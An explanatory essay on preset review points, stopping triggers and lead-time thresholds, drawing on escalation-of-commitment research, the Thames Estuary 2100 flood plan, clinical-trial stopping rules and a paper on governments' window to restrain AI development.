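# Preset review points and reassessment triggers in large, long-running research programmes

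## What preset review points are and why programmes commit to them

A preset review point is a time, chosen before a research programme begins, when the people responsible must reassess the programme and decide how far to continue it. Long programmes often pair review points with triggers, which are conditions written down in advance that start a review or an action. Clinical trials rely on both, defence and space agencies use them to contain costs, and AI companies have more recently published triggers for their own work. The practice rests on the claim that a group will set a fairer standard for its own project before bad news comes than after. Psychologists have tested versions of that claim since the 1970s, and the results are more mixed than its reputation suggests.

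In an invented example, a river authority pays a university team to spend ten years releasing a leaf-eating beetle against an invasive water weed. The main worry is that the beetle will move on to a native water lily. In the third autumn, divers inspect the lilies and find beetle damage on 6% of them.

Suppose nobody wrote anything down beforehand. One team member points out that the summer was dry and that stressed plants attract insects. Another thinks the divers sampled too close to the release sites. Both points are reasonable. Meanwhile, the weed is declining, four contracts end in spring, and the authority has told the local paper that the lake will be clear within two years. The team decides to monitor the lilies and carry on. A year later the figure is 8%, which looks like a small rise because the team now treats 6% as normal.

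Suppose that before the first release the team and the authority signed a page of rules. Divers inspect the lilies every autumn. If they find that more than 5% are damaged, releases halt that week and an outside panel meets within sixty days. Releases stay halted unless the panel votes to resume them. If the panel upholds the halt, the team may start again only after two surveys in a row find that fewer than 2% are damaged. The panel also meets at the end of years three and six, whatever the divers find.

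They again find 6%. The dry summer is as plausible an explanation as it was before, and it may be correct. But because of the written review point, whoever wants to continue has to convince the panel of that explanation, and the beetles stay in their tanks in the meantime. Without the review point, whoever wanted to stop would have had to make the case.

The fixed meetings in years three and six are *review points*, sometimes called break-points. The *trigger* is the whole written condition, "damage on more than 5% of lilies in an autumn survey". Its *indicator* is the quantity or event the team watches, here damage to the lilies, and its *threshold* is the value of the indicator at which the trigger is met, here 5%. The *default* is what happens if nobody decides otherwise. With the written page, releases stay halted, whereas in the version without it they went on. The *restart condition*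 is what the team must show before paused work resumes, here the two surveys under 2%.

A review panel can expand the programme (for example, to a second lake), continue it unchanged, restrict it (for example, by allowing beetles only inside netted enclosures) or stop it. The option to expand matters as much as the option to stop, because a team that can only lose from a review has good reason to dread it.

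### Why the decision goes wrong when it comes later

Part of the trouble is sunk cost, the money and effort already spent that can't be recovered. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people earn a lottery ticket by doing real work, then offered to swap it for a plainly better one. Most people swapped, but 23% kept the worse ticket. Only about a third of the effect came from the general tendency to overvalue what one owns.

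Escalation of commitment is the stronger claim that people put *more* into a failing course of action when they chose it themselves. In the founding experiment, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students role-played an investment decision at a company with falling income. Some students chose which of two product lines would get extra money, while others read that somebody else had chosen. They then saw five years of results, good or bad for the chosen line, and divided a further $20 million between the two. Students who had picked a losing line gave it far more of the new money than students who had inherited the same losing line, even though who made the first choice has no bearing on which line will earn more. A later review, *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (Staw, 1981), described how escalation can feed itself, because a bigger stake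 often offers a way to win back what the last one lost, and each setback then becomes a reason to commit more.

Staw's experiment has not held up especially well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave his scenario to 365 Polish speakers, about one and a half times his sample, and found no escalation. Participants gave more to whichever product was doing better. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, in *Escalation Bias*, had earlier run seven comparisons on advertising and product-design decisions with 365 subjects and found little sign of escalation. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the Polish study and one other attempt, which had mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial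 support.

Staw asked the students who had made the first choice to justify it briefly, and Białek and colleagues dropped that step, which may matter. If escalation depends on having defended a choice, programme directors are more prone to it than survey participants, because they defend their choices in every grant report. That is a guess, however, and escalation can't be assumed to occur in every case.

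Some people even do the opposite. In *De-Escalation of Commitment in Oil Exploration*, Garland, Sandefur and Rogers (1990) gave petroleum geologists scenarios with one to four dry wells, and the more dry wells there were, the less willing the geologists were to go on. A dry well is lost money, but it is also evidence that the oil isn't there, and geologists know how to interpret it. Damage on 6% of lilies after a dry summer is much harder to interpret, so it is easier to stay hopeful.

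Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, tried to find where the hope gets in. They modelled how a manager revises an estimate of one fact about a new product, say its market share. In simplified notation:

$$b_2 = \alpha_1 n + \alpha_2 b_1 + \alpha_3 s_1$$

Here $b_1$ is the estimate at launch, $n$ the new information, $b_2$ the revised estimate and $s_1$ the manager's overall opinion of the product at launch. The terms in $n$ and $b_1$ come from weighting the new information and the old estimate by their reliability. The coefficient $\alpha_3$ should be zero, because liking a product is not evidence about its market share. A positive $\alpha_3$ means that early enthusiasm is affecting how the manager interprets later data. Biyalogorsky and colleagues concluded from an experiment that varied managers' involvement, their initial beliefs and the size of the disappointment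 that misused early optimism drives persistence, even in managers who did not make the launch decision. A new director who has read the same favourable brief can therefore make the same mistake.

People can also have reasons to continue a programme that don't involve faulty reasoning. By year three, the beetle programme's staff depend on renewal for their salaries, and an official's reputation depends on it too. In geoengineering research, the large-scale version of this worry is called lock-in. In experiments with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that people rated decision-makers who escalated their commitment after a prior investment as more competent, warmer and more confident than those who didn't. Without the prior investment, the pattern reversed. A director may therefore look worse for stopping a programme even when stopping is the right decision.

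Experiments have also found that people's wish to continue a project grows as it nears completion, whether or not they are responsible for it. Rats similarly run faster through a maze as they near the food. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, reviews this work and uses it to argue against stopping rules.

### Whether a rule made in advance helps

Scheduling reviews does not ensure that weak projects are stopped. Companies that develop new products usually have several points at which they can end a project, but Schmidt (1996), in *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*, observed that they often let projects continue even when the forecasts are poor.

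Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested five decision aids on senior executives, who showed a strong bias towards keeping a failing product. Better information did little. Having executives commit at launch to a stopping rule they had devised themselves also did little, which casts doubt on whether a team will obey triggers it writes for itself. Committing the executives to a rule already set for them worked better, and bringing in a new decision-maker at the moment of choice worked marginally better still. No aid removed the bias entirely. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, later questioned whether changing the decision-maker is always necessary, at least where a first investment gives the option of making a larger one.

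Liang adapted the same kind of case for MBA students. In it, a valve company has launched a product whose market share has slipped to 23.75% after two years. Some students read that the share must be at least 25%, while others had no minimum. Some played the manager who launched the product, and others played a manager who took it over. A further study repeated this with a minimum of 10% and a share of 9.5%. Its instructions said explicitly that the project should end if the share fell below 10%, so every student given that minimum should have stopped.

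| Share of students who continued | With a rule | Without a rule |
|---|---|---|
| 25% minimum, launched the product | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% minimum, took it over | 68.8% | 35.5% |
| 10% minimum, launched the product | 65% | 60% |
| 10% minimum, took it over | 56% | 25% |

The rule backfired. Across both roles, 72.6% of students with the 25% rule continued, compared with 50.8% of those without it. With the 10% rule, 60% continued, compared with 42.9% without it, a difference of only marginal statistical significance. Nearly all of the increase was among students who had taken the product over, the role that did best in the 1997 experiment. Liang argues that the minimum became a target. A result of 23.75% is a failure by the original goals but is close to 25%, and students with a rule did rate the result as less bad and the goal as more attainable.

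Liang's experiments are good evidence against a numerical threshold with no consequence attached, but they leave open how one with a consequence would have done. The participants were students doing a half-hour exercise, all of them saw a near miss, and Liang did not test how near a miss has to be. Perhaps more importantly, nothing happened at 25%. The students learned of the threshold and then decided freely, with no default to overturn and nobody to answer to. Under the beetle team's page, by contrast, the halt comes before any argument about it.

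### The case against binding oneself

A rule can be bad even if people obey it. The team picks its 5% threshold before releasing any beetles into the lake, when it knows least. Native insects may already damage 4% of the lilies in an ordinary year. Someone with three seasons of survey data would choose a different number, and might well choose a different plant.

A rigid rule can also end good work. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, distinguish persisting with a failing project from abandoning a promising one too early. If stopping is automatic, a false alarm, meaning a trigger met when there is no real problem, ends a promising project too early. This mistake is harder to see than persisting with a failing project, which keeps producing bad reports, because nothing records what the stopped project would have achieved. The replications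 are also patchy, so a critic can fairly say that binding addresses a problem the programme may not have, and binding would have done little for the oil geologists.

Much of this criticism loses its force once one distinguishes between committing to review and committing to act. If a programme commits to review, a named body must look at the evidence and decide what to do when the trigger is met. The programme gives up only the option to ignore the evidence, and it can still use everything it has learned since the start. But it remains exposed to all the pressures described above, because the reviewers can still talk themselves into carrying on. If it instead commits to act, the work shrinks or ends without further debate once the trigger is met. This avoids those pressures and is faster, but the programme cannot use later knowledge, including the knowledge that the threshold was wrong.

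Some rough algebra shows what the choice turns on. Let $p$ be the chance that a met trigger signals a real problem, $H$ the harm that stopping then prevents, and $V$ the value that stopping destroys if the alarm is false. Compared with carrying on, a promise to stop is worth $pH - (1-p)V$ when the trigger is met. A promise to review is worth $prH - (1-p)qV - c$, where $r$ is the chance that reviewers stop a programme with a real problem, $q$ the chance that they stop a sound one, and $c$ the cost of the review. Automatic stopping is better when

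$$p(1-r)H + c > (1-p)(1-q)V$$

Ignorance at the start lowers $p$, which favours review, while escalation lowers $r$, which favours automatic stopping. Suppose half of all alarms are real ($p = 0.5$), reviews cost almost nothing, and reviewers wrongly stop one sound programme in ten. If reviewers catch half of the real problems ($r = 0.5$), automatic stopping is better only if the harm is more than 1.8 times the value at stake. If they catch one in five ($r = 0.2$), that figure falls to about 1.1. These quantities are rarely known, and the algebra omits the harm that builds up while a panel deliberates, but it shows why the quality of the reviewers matters as much as that of the threshold.

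The beetle page combines the two promises by committing the team to a temporary halt and leaving the lasting decision to a review. If the drought was to blame, the programme loses a couple of months of releases and then continues. This is often a sensible compromise, though it depends on pauses doing little harm. If the breeding colony dies without a steady outlet, or trained staff leave during the gap, a sixty-day halt can end the programme by itself, and the authority would do better to promise only a very quick review.

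### What "pre-registered" adds to "preset"

A preset rule is one written before the evidence arrives. It can stay private, but then outsiders have to take the team's word for when it was written. Pre-registering the rule means putting a dated copy on public record before the evidence arrives, so that the team cannot quietly replace it.

Research on escalation shows why it matters when a rule was set. Białek and colleagues recruited 425 people and excluded 60 for finishing the survey in under 200 seconds or taking more than 3,000. They justify the cut-off by the very wide range of completion times, so they seem to have chosen it after seeing those times. There is no sign that this affected the result, and they published their data. But readers would need a record from before the study to know whether the cut-off came first. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time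 Versus Money*, repeated an older sunk-cost experiment as a registered report, a format in which reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect any data.

Scientists can and do depart from registered plans. The beetle team could still change its 5% to 10% in the third summer, and it might have a good reason. Anyone who cared about the lilies could then compare the two dated versions and ask the team why it made the change.

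## When to hold a review: dates, milestones, indicators and incidents

The beetle team's rules called for a review on a fixed date and whenever damage to the lilies reached a threshold. A programme can also hold a review when it completes a stage of work or when something goes wrong. Each of these triggers misses things that another would catch, so much of the design work is combining them and deciding how early they need to prompt a review.

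### Four ways to start a review

A calendar date is the hardest condition to dispute, because the panel meets whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Reviews on fixed dates can catch slow drift and problems nobody thought to measure, since the panel can ask about anything. They miss whatever happens between meetings, and when people delay them, it is usually for mundane reasons, such as an unfinished report. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, reviews its plan for the tidal Thames on a fixed cycle. In *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the agency promised an updated plan in 2022, but it published the update, including *Taking an adaptive approach*, in April 2023. It scheduled the next monitoring review for 2025 and added a summary of that review to its online collection, *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023), in August 2026. A year's delay matters little for a plan that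 covers a century, but it would defeat the purpose of a quarterly review.

A milestone review happens when a team finishes one stage and wants to begin another, for example when the beetle team wants to move from netted enclosures to open water. It catches the risks of a deliberate step while it is still easy to wait. However, a programme that gets stuck halfway through a stage never reaches its next milestone, and it may be the one that most needs a review. Teams can also avoid a review by calling the first open-water release an "extended enclosure trial", or by splitting one large step into six small ones, none of which counts as a milestone. Sometimes they hire the staff and order the tanks for the next stage before the review, so the panel is reviewing something that has already begun.

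An indicator crossing a threshold can start a review at any time of year, provided somebody measures it often enough. Indicators don't help with harms nobody measures. The people who run the survey can also choose sites where the lilies look healthy, or postpone the survey when they expect a bad result (late notice is a known problem with cost limits in defence programmes). They can also change the baseline, though not necessarily in bad faith. The Environment Agency notes that revising the water level from which it measures change can move its deadlines even if the projected rate of sea-level rise stays the same.

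Reviews triggered by incidents can catch problems nobody foresaw, but only after harm or a near miss. The catastrophic flood of 1953 led to pressure for the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates that closes off the river when a dangerous tide is coming (The Greenwich Wire, 2026). Officials chose the site in the late 1960s, work began in 1974 and the Queen opened the barrier in 1984, three decades after the flood. A team that wants to avoid an incident review will usually dispute whether the event was an incident. If a warden finds one of the beetles in the next valley, for example, the team can call it a stray. It helps to list in advance which events count, including near misses, and to let somebody outside the team declare an incident.

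Programmes combine fixed dates with event triggers because a trigger that never goes off may mean either that there is no problem or that observers are looking in the wrong place. A dated review limits how long that mistake can last and lets the panel ask whether the indicator is still the right one. Event triggers limit how much can go wrong between dates. The Thames plan relies mainly on dates, which can make it slow to respond to new evidence. New national climate projections came out in 2018, three years after the plan's first review, and the agency changed its deadlines in 2023. The sea rises slowly enough for that delay to be acceptable. For a faster risk, the publication of new projections should itself trigger a review.

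### How early the threshold has to be

If the threshold for a review is set at the danger level, the review will come too late, because the programme needs time to notice the problem and respond. The faster the indicator grows, the further below the danger level the threshold should be.

Suppose the indicator doubles every $D$ months, reviews come every $I$ months, and an effective response takes $L$ months from the review that finds the problem. In the worst case, the indicator crosses the threshold the day after a review. Nobody notices for $I$ months, and the response isn't in place for another $L$. Over that time the indicator doubles $(I+L)/D$ times. If it starts at the threshold $T$ and must not pass the danger level $X$, then

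$$T = \frac{X}{2^{(I+L)/D}}$$

Take reviews every three months and a six-month response, so $I + L = 9$. If the indicator doubles every four months, it goes through 2.25 doublings before the response takes effect and grows by a factor of about 4.8. The threshold therefore has to sit at about 21% of the danger level. If it doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of about 2.4, and the threshold can sit at about 41%. Other schedules give quite different answers:

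| Schedule | Threshold if the indicator doubles every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring, 6-month response | 35% of danger level | 55% |
| Review every 3 months, 6-month response | 21% | 41% |
| Review every 3 months, 12-month response | 7% | 23% |
| Review every 12 months, 6-month response | 4% | 17% |

Only the sum of $I$ and $L$ matters, so shortening the response by a month helps as much as shortening the interval between reviews by a month. With yearly reviews and fast growth, the threshold drops to 4% of the danger level. Ordinary variation could easily exceed that, which would cause constant false alarms. $L$ also has to include the time people spend analysing data, convening a panel and arguing. This is another reason to favour the beetle team's temporary halt, because stopping releases within a week removes the panel's sixty days from $L$.

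The formula assumes steady growth at a known rate, and underestimating that rate is worse than overestimating it. If the team sets its threshold at 41% because it expects a seven-month doubling time, and the true figure is four months, the indicator can reach almost twice the danger level before the response is in place. Overestimating the rate only makes the review earlier than necessary, which is a reason to plan for the fastest plausible growth. Late reviews create the same risk. With a four-month doubling time and a threshold at 21%, one review held three months late lets the indicator reach about 1.7 times the danger level.

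The danger level is also an assumption, and often a weaker one. The threshold is proportional to it, so if lilies start to die out at half the damage the team assumed, the threshold should have been half as high. If an indicator rises by a fixed amount $r$ each month instead of doubling, the threshold is $X - r(I+L)$.

A sudden jump in the indicator does the most damage to the result. Suppose the threshold is 21% of the danger level and the programme carries on because the latest review found 20%. If the indicator jumps fivefold a week later, it reaches the danger level, and the response may still be nearly nine months away. A team can allow for a jump by a factor $J$ by dividing the threshold by $J$ again, which gives about 10% for a twofold jump and 4% for a fivefold one. If $J$ is large enough, the threshold falls below the indicator's normal value, and the programme can comply only by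 never starting.

More frequent measurement helps only a little here, because even someone who sees the jump at once must still wait $L$ months. Preparing the response beforehand helps more, as does holding a milestone review before any step that could plausibly cause a jump, such as releasing a new strain of beetle. This use of milestone reviews is perhaps the best argument for keeping them in a programme that already has good indicators, though some jumps will happen without any deliberate step.

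### Two plans built on lead time

Planners who deal with rising seas have worked on this problem for longer than most, because flood defences take decades to build. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method in which planners describe a long-term goal, commit only to short-term actions, and set up a framework for choosing later ones. The method combines two older approaches, adaptive policymaking and adaptation pathways. Adaptive policymaking contributes *signposts*, which are indicators that planners monitor to see whether the plan needs to change. Adaptation pathways contributes a map of possible sequences of actions, showing which options remain open after each choice. The paper illustrates the method with a plan for managing water in the Rhine Delta in the Netherlands.

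Later work in the same tradition distinguishes an early signal from the trigger that starts a change of course, and places both before harm begins. The gap between the trigger and the harm is meant to cover the lead time, as in the formula above.

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan combines scheduled reviews with monitored indicators. The Environment Agency and its partners first published it in 2012, and the defences it covers protect 1.42 million people. The agency checks ten indicators every five years and rewrites the plan every ten. The indicators range from sea level and river flows to the condition of flood walls and public attitudes to risk. At each review the agency can change the dates by which it must raise the defences, but it does not propose to change the heights. The plan therefore commits the agency to raising the defences when conditions require it, and the dates are forecasts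 of when that will be.

One of those conditions is how often the Thames Barrier closes. The agency wants to keep closures to an average of 50 a year, because more would leave too little time for maintenance and make the gates less reliable. Raising the walls upstream reduces the need to close the barrier, but the yearly number of closures is a very noisy guide to when that work is due. From the barrier's opening until mid-2020, only three years had more than ten closures, and one of those, 2013–14, had 50. A trigger set at 50 closures in a single year would have gone off then, although no later year up to mid-2020 had more than ten. A trigger that required a statistically significant upward trend would not have gone off by the 2021 review.

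So the agency forecasts closures instead of waiting for them. *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* (Brand and Haigh) describes a model that simulates many possible futures and gives a range of closure numbers for each year. It accounts for sea-level rise, tidal cycles, storm surges, river flow and errors in tide forecasts. Partly because of this tool, the agency brought the deadline for raising the upstream defences forward from 2065 to 2050.

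Such a large change would have been hard to predict from measured sea levels. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), the plan's first review, found that the sea had risen by about 4.5 mm a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan projected, and judged a much faster rise unlikely. The later change came mostly from the analysis. The agency adopted the highest of the new national projections and a higher baseline for spring tides. Brand and Haigh attribute part of the shift to peaks in the tidal cycle. A trigger tied to measured sea level would probably have missed these changes, but the scheduled review caught them because it examined the plan's assumptions as well as its measurements.

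*Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the Environment Agency also moved the date for deciding how to replace or upgrade the barrier from 2050 to 2040, to leave time for planning and approval before construction. The new arrangement has to be working by 2070. The agency now expects planning for the downstream upgrades to take ten to fifteen years instead of five, but the upgrades are still due by 2040. Planning must therefore start between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035.

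In August 2026, The Greenwich Wire relayed a *Financial Times* report that agency officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because its gates close more often than expected. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build. The plan's decision date of 2040 would allow 30 years for construction before 2070. If the new replacement dates and the 30-year building time are both right, the decision would be needed between 2020 and 2030, ten to twenty years earlier than planned.

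They may not be right, because the estimates are second-hand, thirty years is the upper end, and the agency's named spokesperson said only that it was assessing options. The existing barrier opened about fifteen years after its site was chosen, and at that pace a new one decided on in 2040 would open by about 2055. The plan already commits the agency to reassessing all the options by 2030, and the lead time looks like the figure most worth checking before then.

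### Monitoring with no action attached

Good forecasts achieve little if nobody has to act on them. The Thames agency aims to keep at least 98% of the estuary's flood walls and embankments in the required condition, but by 2021 the figure had fallen from 98.6% to 97.5%. The agency said it would prioritise repairs to its own substandard defences, but it maintains only 12% of the total by number. Outside the area covered by a Victorian law, it has no express power to make other owners do the work, so for most of the defences it responds to a missed target by talking to the owner.

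The Christmas Island pipistrelle, a tiny bat that lived only on an Australian island in the Indian Ocean, is a much worse case. Researchers tracked its decline for more than a decade and knew roughly how fast it was disappearing, but nobody had agreed on a population size at which captive breeding had to begin. By the time the government approved an attempt to catch the survivors, in 2009, searchers could find only one bat, and they failed to catch it. Nobody has recorded the species since.

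In terms of the formula, the surveys kept $I$ short, but $L$ had no limit because the response included however long the government took to decide. Under a written rule to start captive breeding below a certain count, breeding might have begun too early and wasted money on a species that was going to recover, but it would have begun while there were still enough bats to breed. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* treats who should monitor what, when and for whom as a question for planners to settle at the outset. The pipistrelle's monitors knew what to monitor, but no one was bound to act on their findings.

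### Reviewing while it is still possible to stop

The beetle team's rules only halt further releases, a flaw that the lead-time formula doesn't reveal. Once the beetles are breeding in the lake, halting releases leaves thousands of them on the lilies, so the panel's vote makes little difference. If a programme can no longer be stopped after some time $S$, the last useful review falls at $S - L$, however low the indicator is then. The beetle programme therefore needs a review before the first open-water release, and probably another before the first winter that beetles could survive outdoors.

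In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies this kind of reasoning to AI by asking whether governments that later came to see its development as unacceptably risky could still restrain it. The paper assumes they would do so by banning training runs above a set amount of computation, gathering AI chips into monitored data centres, restricting research that undermines the ban, and checking one another's compliance.

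Training a leading AI model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, but the finished model can run on a handful. Once somebody has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would therefore need to watch even small groups of chips. Deleting the model would not remove that need, because ordinary training leaves many copies and nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival state that all of them are gone.

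Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the option. Five are almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a dangerous model and the discovery of more efficient training methods. Six are difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and society's growing dependence on AI. The other four, such as companies' political influence and states' refusal to accept inspection, are reversible. Barnett assigned these categories by judgement rather than measurement. They are most convincing when they rest on facts about copying files and less convincing on politics, where the paper concedes that job losses could turn the public towards restraint.

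More efficient training also lowers the danger level itself, which the timing formula assumes is fixed. Barnett cites published estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between three and sixty each year. Suppose a government reviews its limit every three months and needs six months to tighten it. It should set the limit at about 44% of the amount that is dangerous today if the yearly fall is threefold, or about 5% if it is sixtyfold. The estimates are too far apart to settle on a number, and measuring how capable AI systems are is a separate difficulty.

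Barnett sees this ignorance as a reason to act early. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or knows before training what a model will be able to do, so governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. A sceptic can answer that this argument would have worked equally well five years ago and will still work in five years. If no indicator can show that the chance to stop is disappearing, none can show that ample time remains, and a government that always acts early will respond to many false alarms. Governments may also become better able to stop in some respects as engineers build better tools for monitoring chips.

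How much the sceptic's point matters depends on what acting early involves. Barnett recommends measures short of a halt, including tracking existing chips, keeping chip manufacture concentrated in a few places, requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities, and opening talks between the United States and China. Barnett describes the costs as relatively small, though they might not seem small to firms that could no longer buy chips directly. Most of these measures shorten $L$. If a government starts counting chips only after deciding to restrain AI, the count delays its response.

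## Setting thresholds when error rates can be calculated: clinical trials

The beetle team chose its 5% threshold without knowing how often native insects would push the damage past it in an ordinary year. People who plan clinical trials can calculate the equivalent error rate. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients at random to a new treatment or a comparison group and count the same outcome in both. If the treatment does nothing, any difference between the groups is due to chance, and statisticians can calculate how often chance would produce a difference of a given size. They can therefore write a *stopping rule*, which sets out the interim results that would end the trial early, and work out before the first patient enrols how often it would end the trial by mistake.

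### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Statisticians usually express the difference between two groups as a z-value, which is the difference divided by its standard error (roughly, the size of difference that luck alone would typically produce). If researchers analyse their data once and claim an effect whenever z is outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96, they will wrongly claim one for 5% of the treatments that have no effect. This mistake is called a false positive. A false alarm from a rule that stops a trial for benefit is a mistake of this kind.

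Each additional look at the data increases the chance of a false positive. With equally spaced looks, the chance that the test statistic for a useless treatment crosses 1.96 at least once is 8.3% for two looks, 10.7% for three, 12.6% for four and 14.2% for five. For five separate trials, it would be about 23%. The chance is lower within a single trial because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, describes 10,000 simulated trials of a useless treatment with ten looks each, of which 19% gave a false positive. A team that never stops looking and never adjusts its threshold is certain to see a false positive eventually, which is a problem for a programme with no end date.

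### Boundaries that allow for every look

In a *group sequential* design, planners decide in advance how many times they will look at the data and set each threshold higher than it would be for a single look, so that the overall chance of a false positive stays at 5%. They can divide that 5% among the looks in different ways. Pocock's rule, from 1977, uses the same threshold every time. O'Brien and Fleming's, from 1979, starts with a very high threshold and lowers it almost to the usual standard by the last look. For five looks, its threshold at look $k$ is $2.04\sqrt{5/k}$.

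In a hypothetical trial of a blood-pressure drug, researchers review the results after every 80 patients. Patients' readings have a standard deviation of 12 millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

| Look | Patients so far | Extra fall in pressure on the drug | z | Pocock boundary | O'Brien–Fleming boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 4.6 mmHg | 1.7 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 160 | 4.7 mmHg | 2.5 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
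| 3 | 240 | 3.7 mmHg | 2.4 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 320 | 3.0 mmHg | 2.2 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 400 | 2.8 mmHg | 2.3 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

Under Pocock's rule, the trial stops at the second look, and the researchers report a fall in blood pressure of 4.7 mmHg. Under O'Brien and Fleming's rule, it runs to the end, where the test statistic of 2.3 exceeds the threshold of 2.04, and they report a fall of 2.8 mmHg. Under either rule, they conclude that the drug works. Stopping early under Pocock's rule takes 240 fewer patients but gives an estimate 1.7 times as large.

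Under Pocock's rule, a trial that crossed no boundary at earlier looks and reached the last one with a z of 2.3 would be reported as showing no significant effect, even though a single analysis of the same data would have been significant. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* notes that many clinicians find this hard to accept.

The same chapter compares how many patients each rule needs in designs with three looks and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect of the planned size. If such a trial never stops early, Pocock's rule requires 15% more patients than a trial without interim looks, and O'Brien and Fleming's less than 2% more. If the effect is real, Pocock's rule needs 28% fewer patients on average and O'Brien and Fleming's 20% fewer. Pocock's rule therefore suits planners who expect the treatment to work and care most about finishing quickly. O'Brien and Fleming's is better for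 those who want the trial to convince doubters, since it rarely stops a trial on little data.

Both rules assume that the looks come on schedule, but boards meet late, as the Environment Agency did with its Thames plan, and recruitment slows down. *Alpha spending*, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, allows for this by dividing the permitted 5% rate of false positives (alpha) among the looks. Planners fix a formula for how much of the 5% may be used by the time a fraction $t$ of the final data has arrived, say $0.05t^3$. If the board first meets at 30% of the data, it may use $0.05 \times 0.3^3$, or 0.135%, which puts the boundary at a z of about 3.2. If it next meets at 50%, the total allowed is 0.625%, which leaves 0.49% for that meeting, and software converts this into a boundary. The board can add or postpone a meeting and still keep the overall rate at 5%, but it can't call an extra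 meeting because the results look exciting, since the calculation holds only if the timing doesn't depend on the results.

Planners still have to choose whether to schedule interim analyses by date or by the amount of data collected. Mossop, Walmsley and colleagues (2025), in *Practical guidance for conducting high-quality and rapid interim analyses*, drew on 61 published papers and interviews with 19 staff of British trials units. They found that fixed dates make meetings easier to arrange, but if recruitment is unpredictable, planners can't know in advance how many patients each analysis will include. They also warn against needless complexity, because a simple design with few interim analyses may bring most of the benefit.

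### Stopping because success has become unlikely

A trial can also stop for *futility*. SPIRIT's *Item 21b*, part of a standard for what trial protocols should contain, uses the word for cases where a trial that continued would be unlikely to show an important effect. Statisticians often measure this by *conditional power*, the chance that the trial will end in success given the results so far:

$$CP = \Phi\left(\frac{z\sqrt{t} + \theta(1-t) - c}{\sqrt{1-t}}\right)$$

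Here $z$ is the current result, $t$ is the fraction of data collected, $c$ is the threshold at the end, and $\Phi$ is the function that turns a z-value into a probability. The term $\theta$ is the z-value expected at the end of the trial under some assumption about how well the treatment works.

Suppose a trial is halfway through ($t = 0.5$) with a z of 0.5 and needs 1.96 at the end. The planners designed it to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect they hoped for, which makes $\theta$ about 3.24. If that effect is real, conditional power is 51%, and carrying on looks reasonable. If the true effect instead matches the one seen so far, $\theta$ is about 0.71 and conditional power is 4%.

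The data are identical in both calculations, so a plan to stop "if conditional power falls below 20%" must also specify the assumption used to calculate it. If the team can choose the assumption afterwards, early enthusiasm can again influence the decision, in the way Biyalogorsky and colleagues described for product managers. A futility rule can't raise the false-positive rate, because it only ends trials without a claim of success, but it may lead the team to abandon a treatment that works.

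### Why harm needs less proof than benefit

Trial plans often require less evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit. A claim of benefit has to persuade doctors who will prescribe the treatment to people outside the trial, and a premature claim can put an ineffective drug into wide use. To stop for harm, a monitoring board only has to decide that volunteers should not keep taking an unproven treatment. SPIRIT notes that criteria for harm often differ from those for benefit and may not involve formal statistics. A looser threshold causes more false alarms, some of which will end trials of safe treatments.

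The planners of the Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme on the health of older women, allowed a 5% overall chance of a false positive for benefit and 10% for harm. Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues (2007) explain in *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* that the priority was to protect volunteers, particularly because the women were apparently healthy.

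### The Women's Health Initiative

Between 1993 and 1998, one of the programme's trials enrolled 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 and gave them either a daily pill of oestrogen and progestin or a placebo. Earlier studies, which compared women who happened to take hormones with women who didn't, suggested that hormones might cut the risk of heart disease by 40% to 50%. The trial was designed to test this over about eight and a half years. Heart disease was the main outcome for benefit, and breast cancer the main outcome for harm.

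An independent monitoring board was to review the results twice a year, at 15 interim looks with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries. To prepare the rules, statisticians wrote imaginary sets of results and asked board members whether they would stop the trial, continue it or be unable to decide. The exercise showed that a single boundary was not enough, because hormones might prevent one disease while causing another.

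The planners responded with a *global index*, which recorded the first time a woman suffered any of eight events: heart disease, breast cancer, stroke, a blood clot in the lung, endometrial cancer, colorectal cancer, a hip fracture, or death from another cause. The board would consider stopping for benefit only if both heart disease and the index crossed their upper boundaries. It would consider stopping for harm if any disease crossed its lower boundary and the index had a z below −1.0. Meeting either condition committed the board to a review but did not automatically stop the trial. For diseases other than breast cancer, the planners tightened the harm boundaries to allow for the number of diseases they were monitoring.

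The board formally approved the plan in early 1998, shortly after the first interim look. Anderson and colleagues report that the plan had been close to final for the preceding year, but their account is the only evidence of this.

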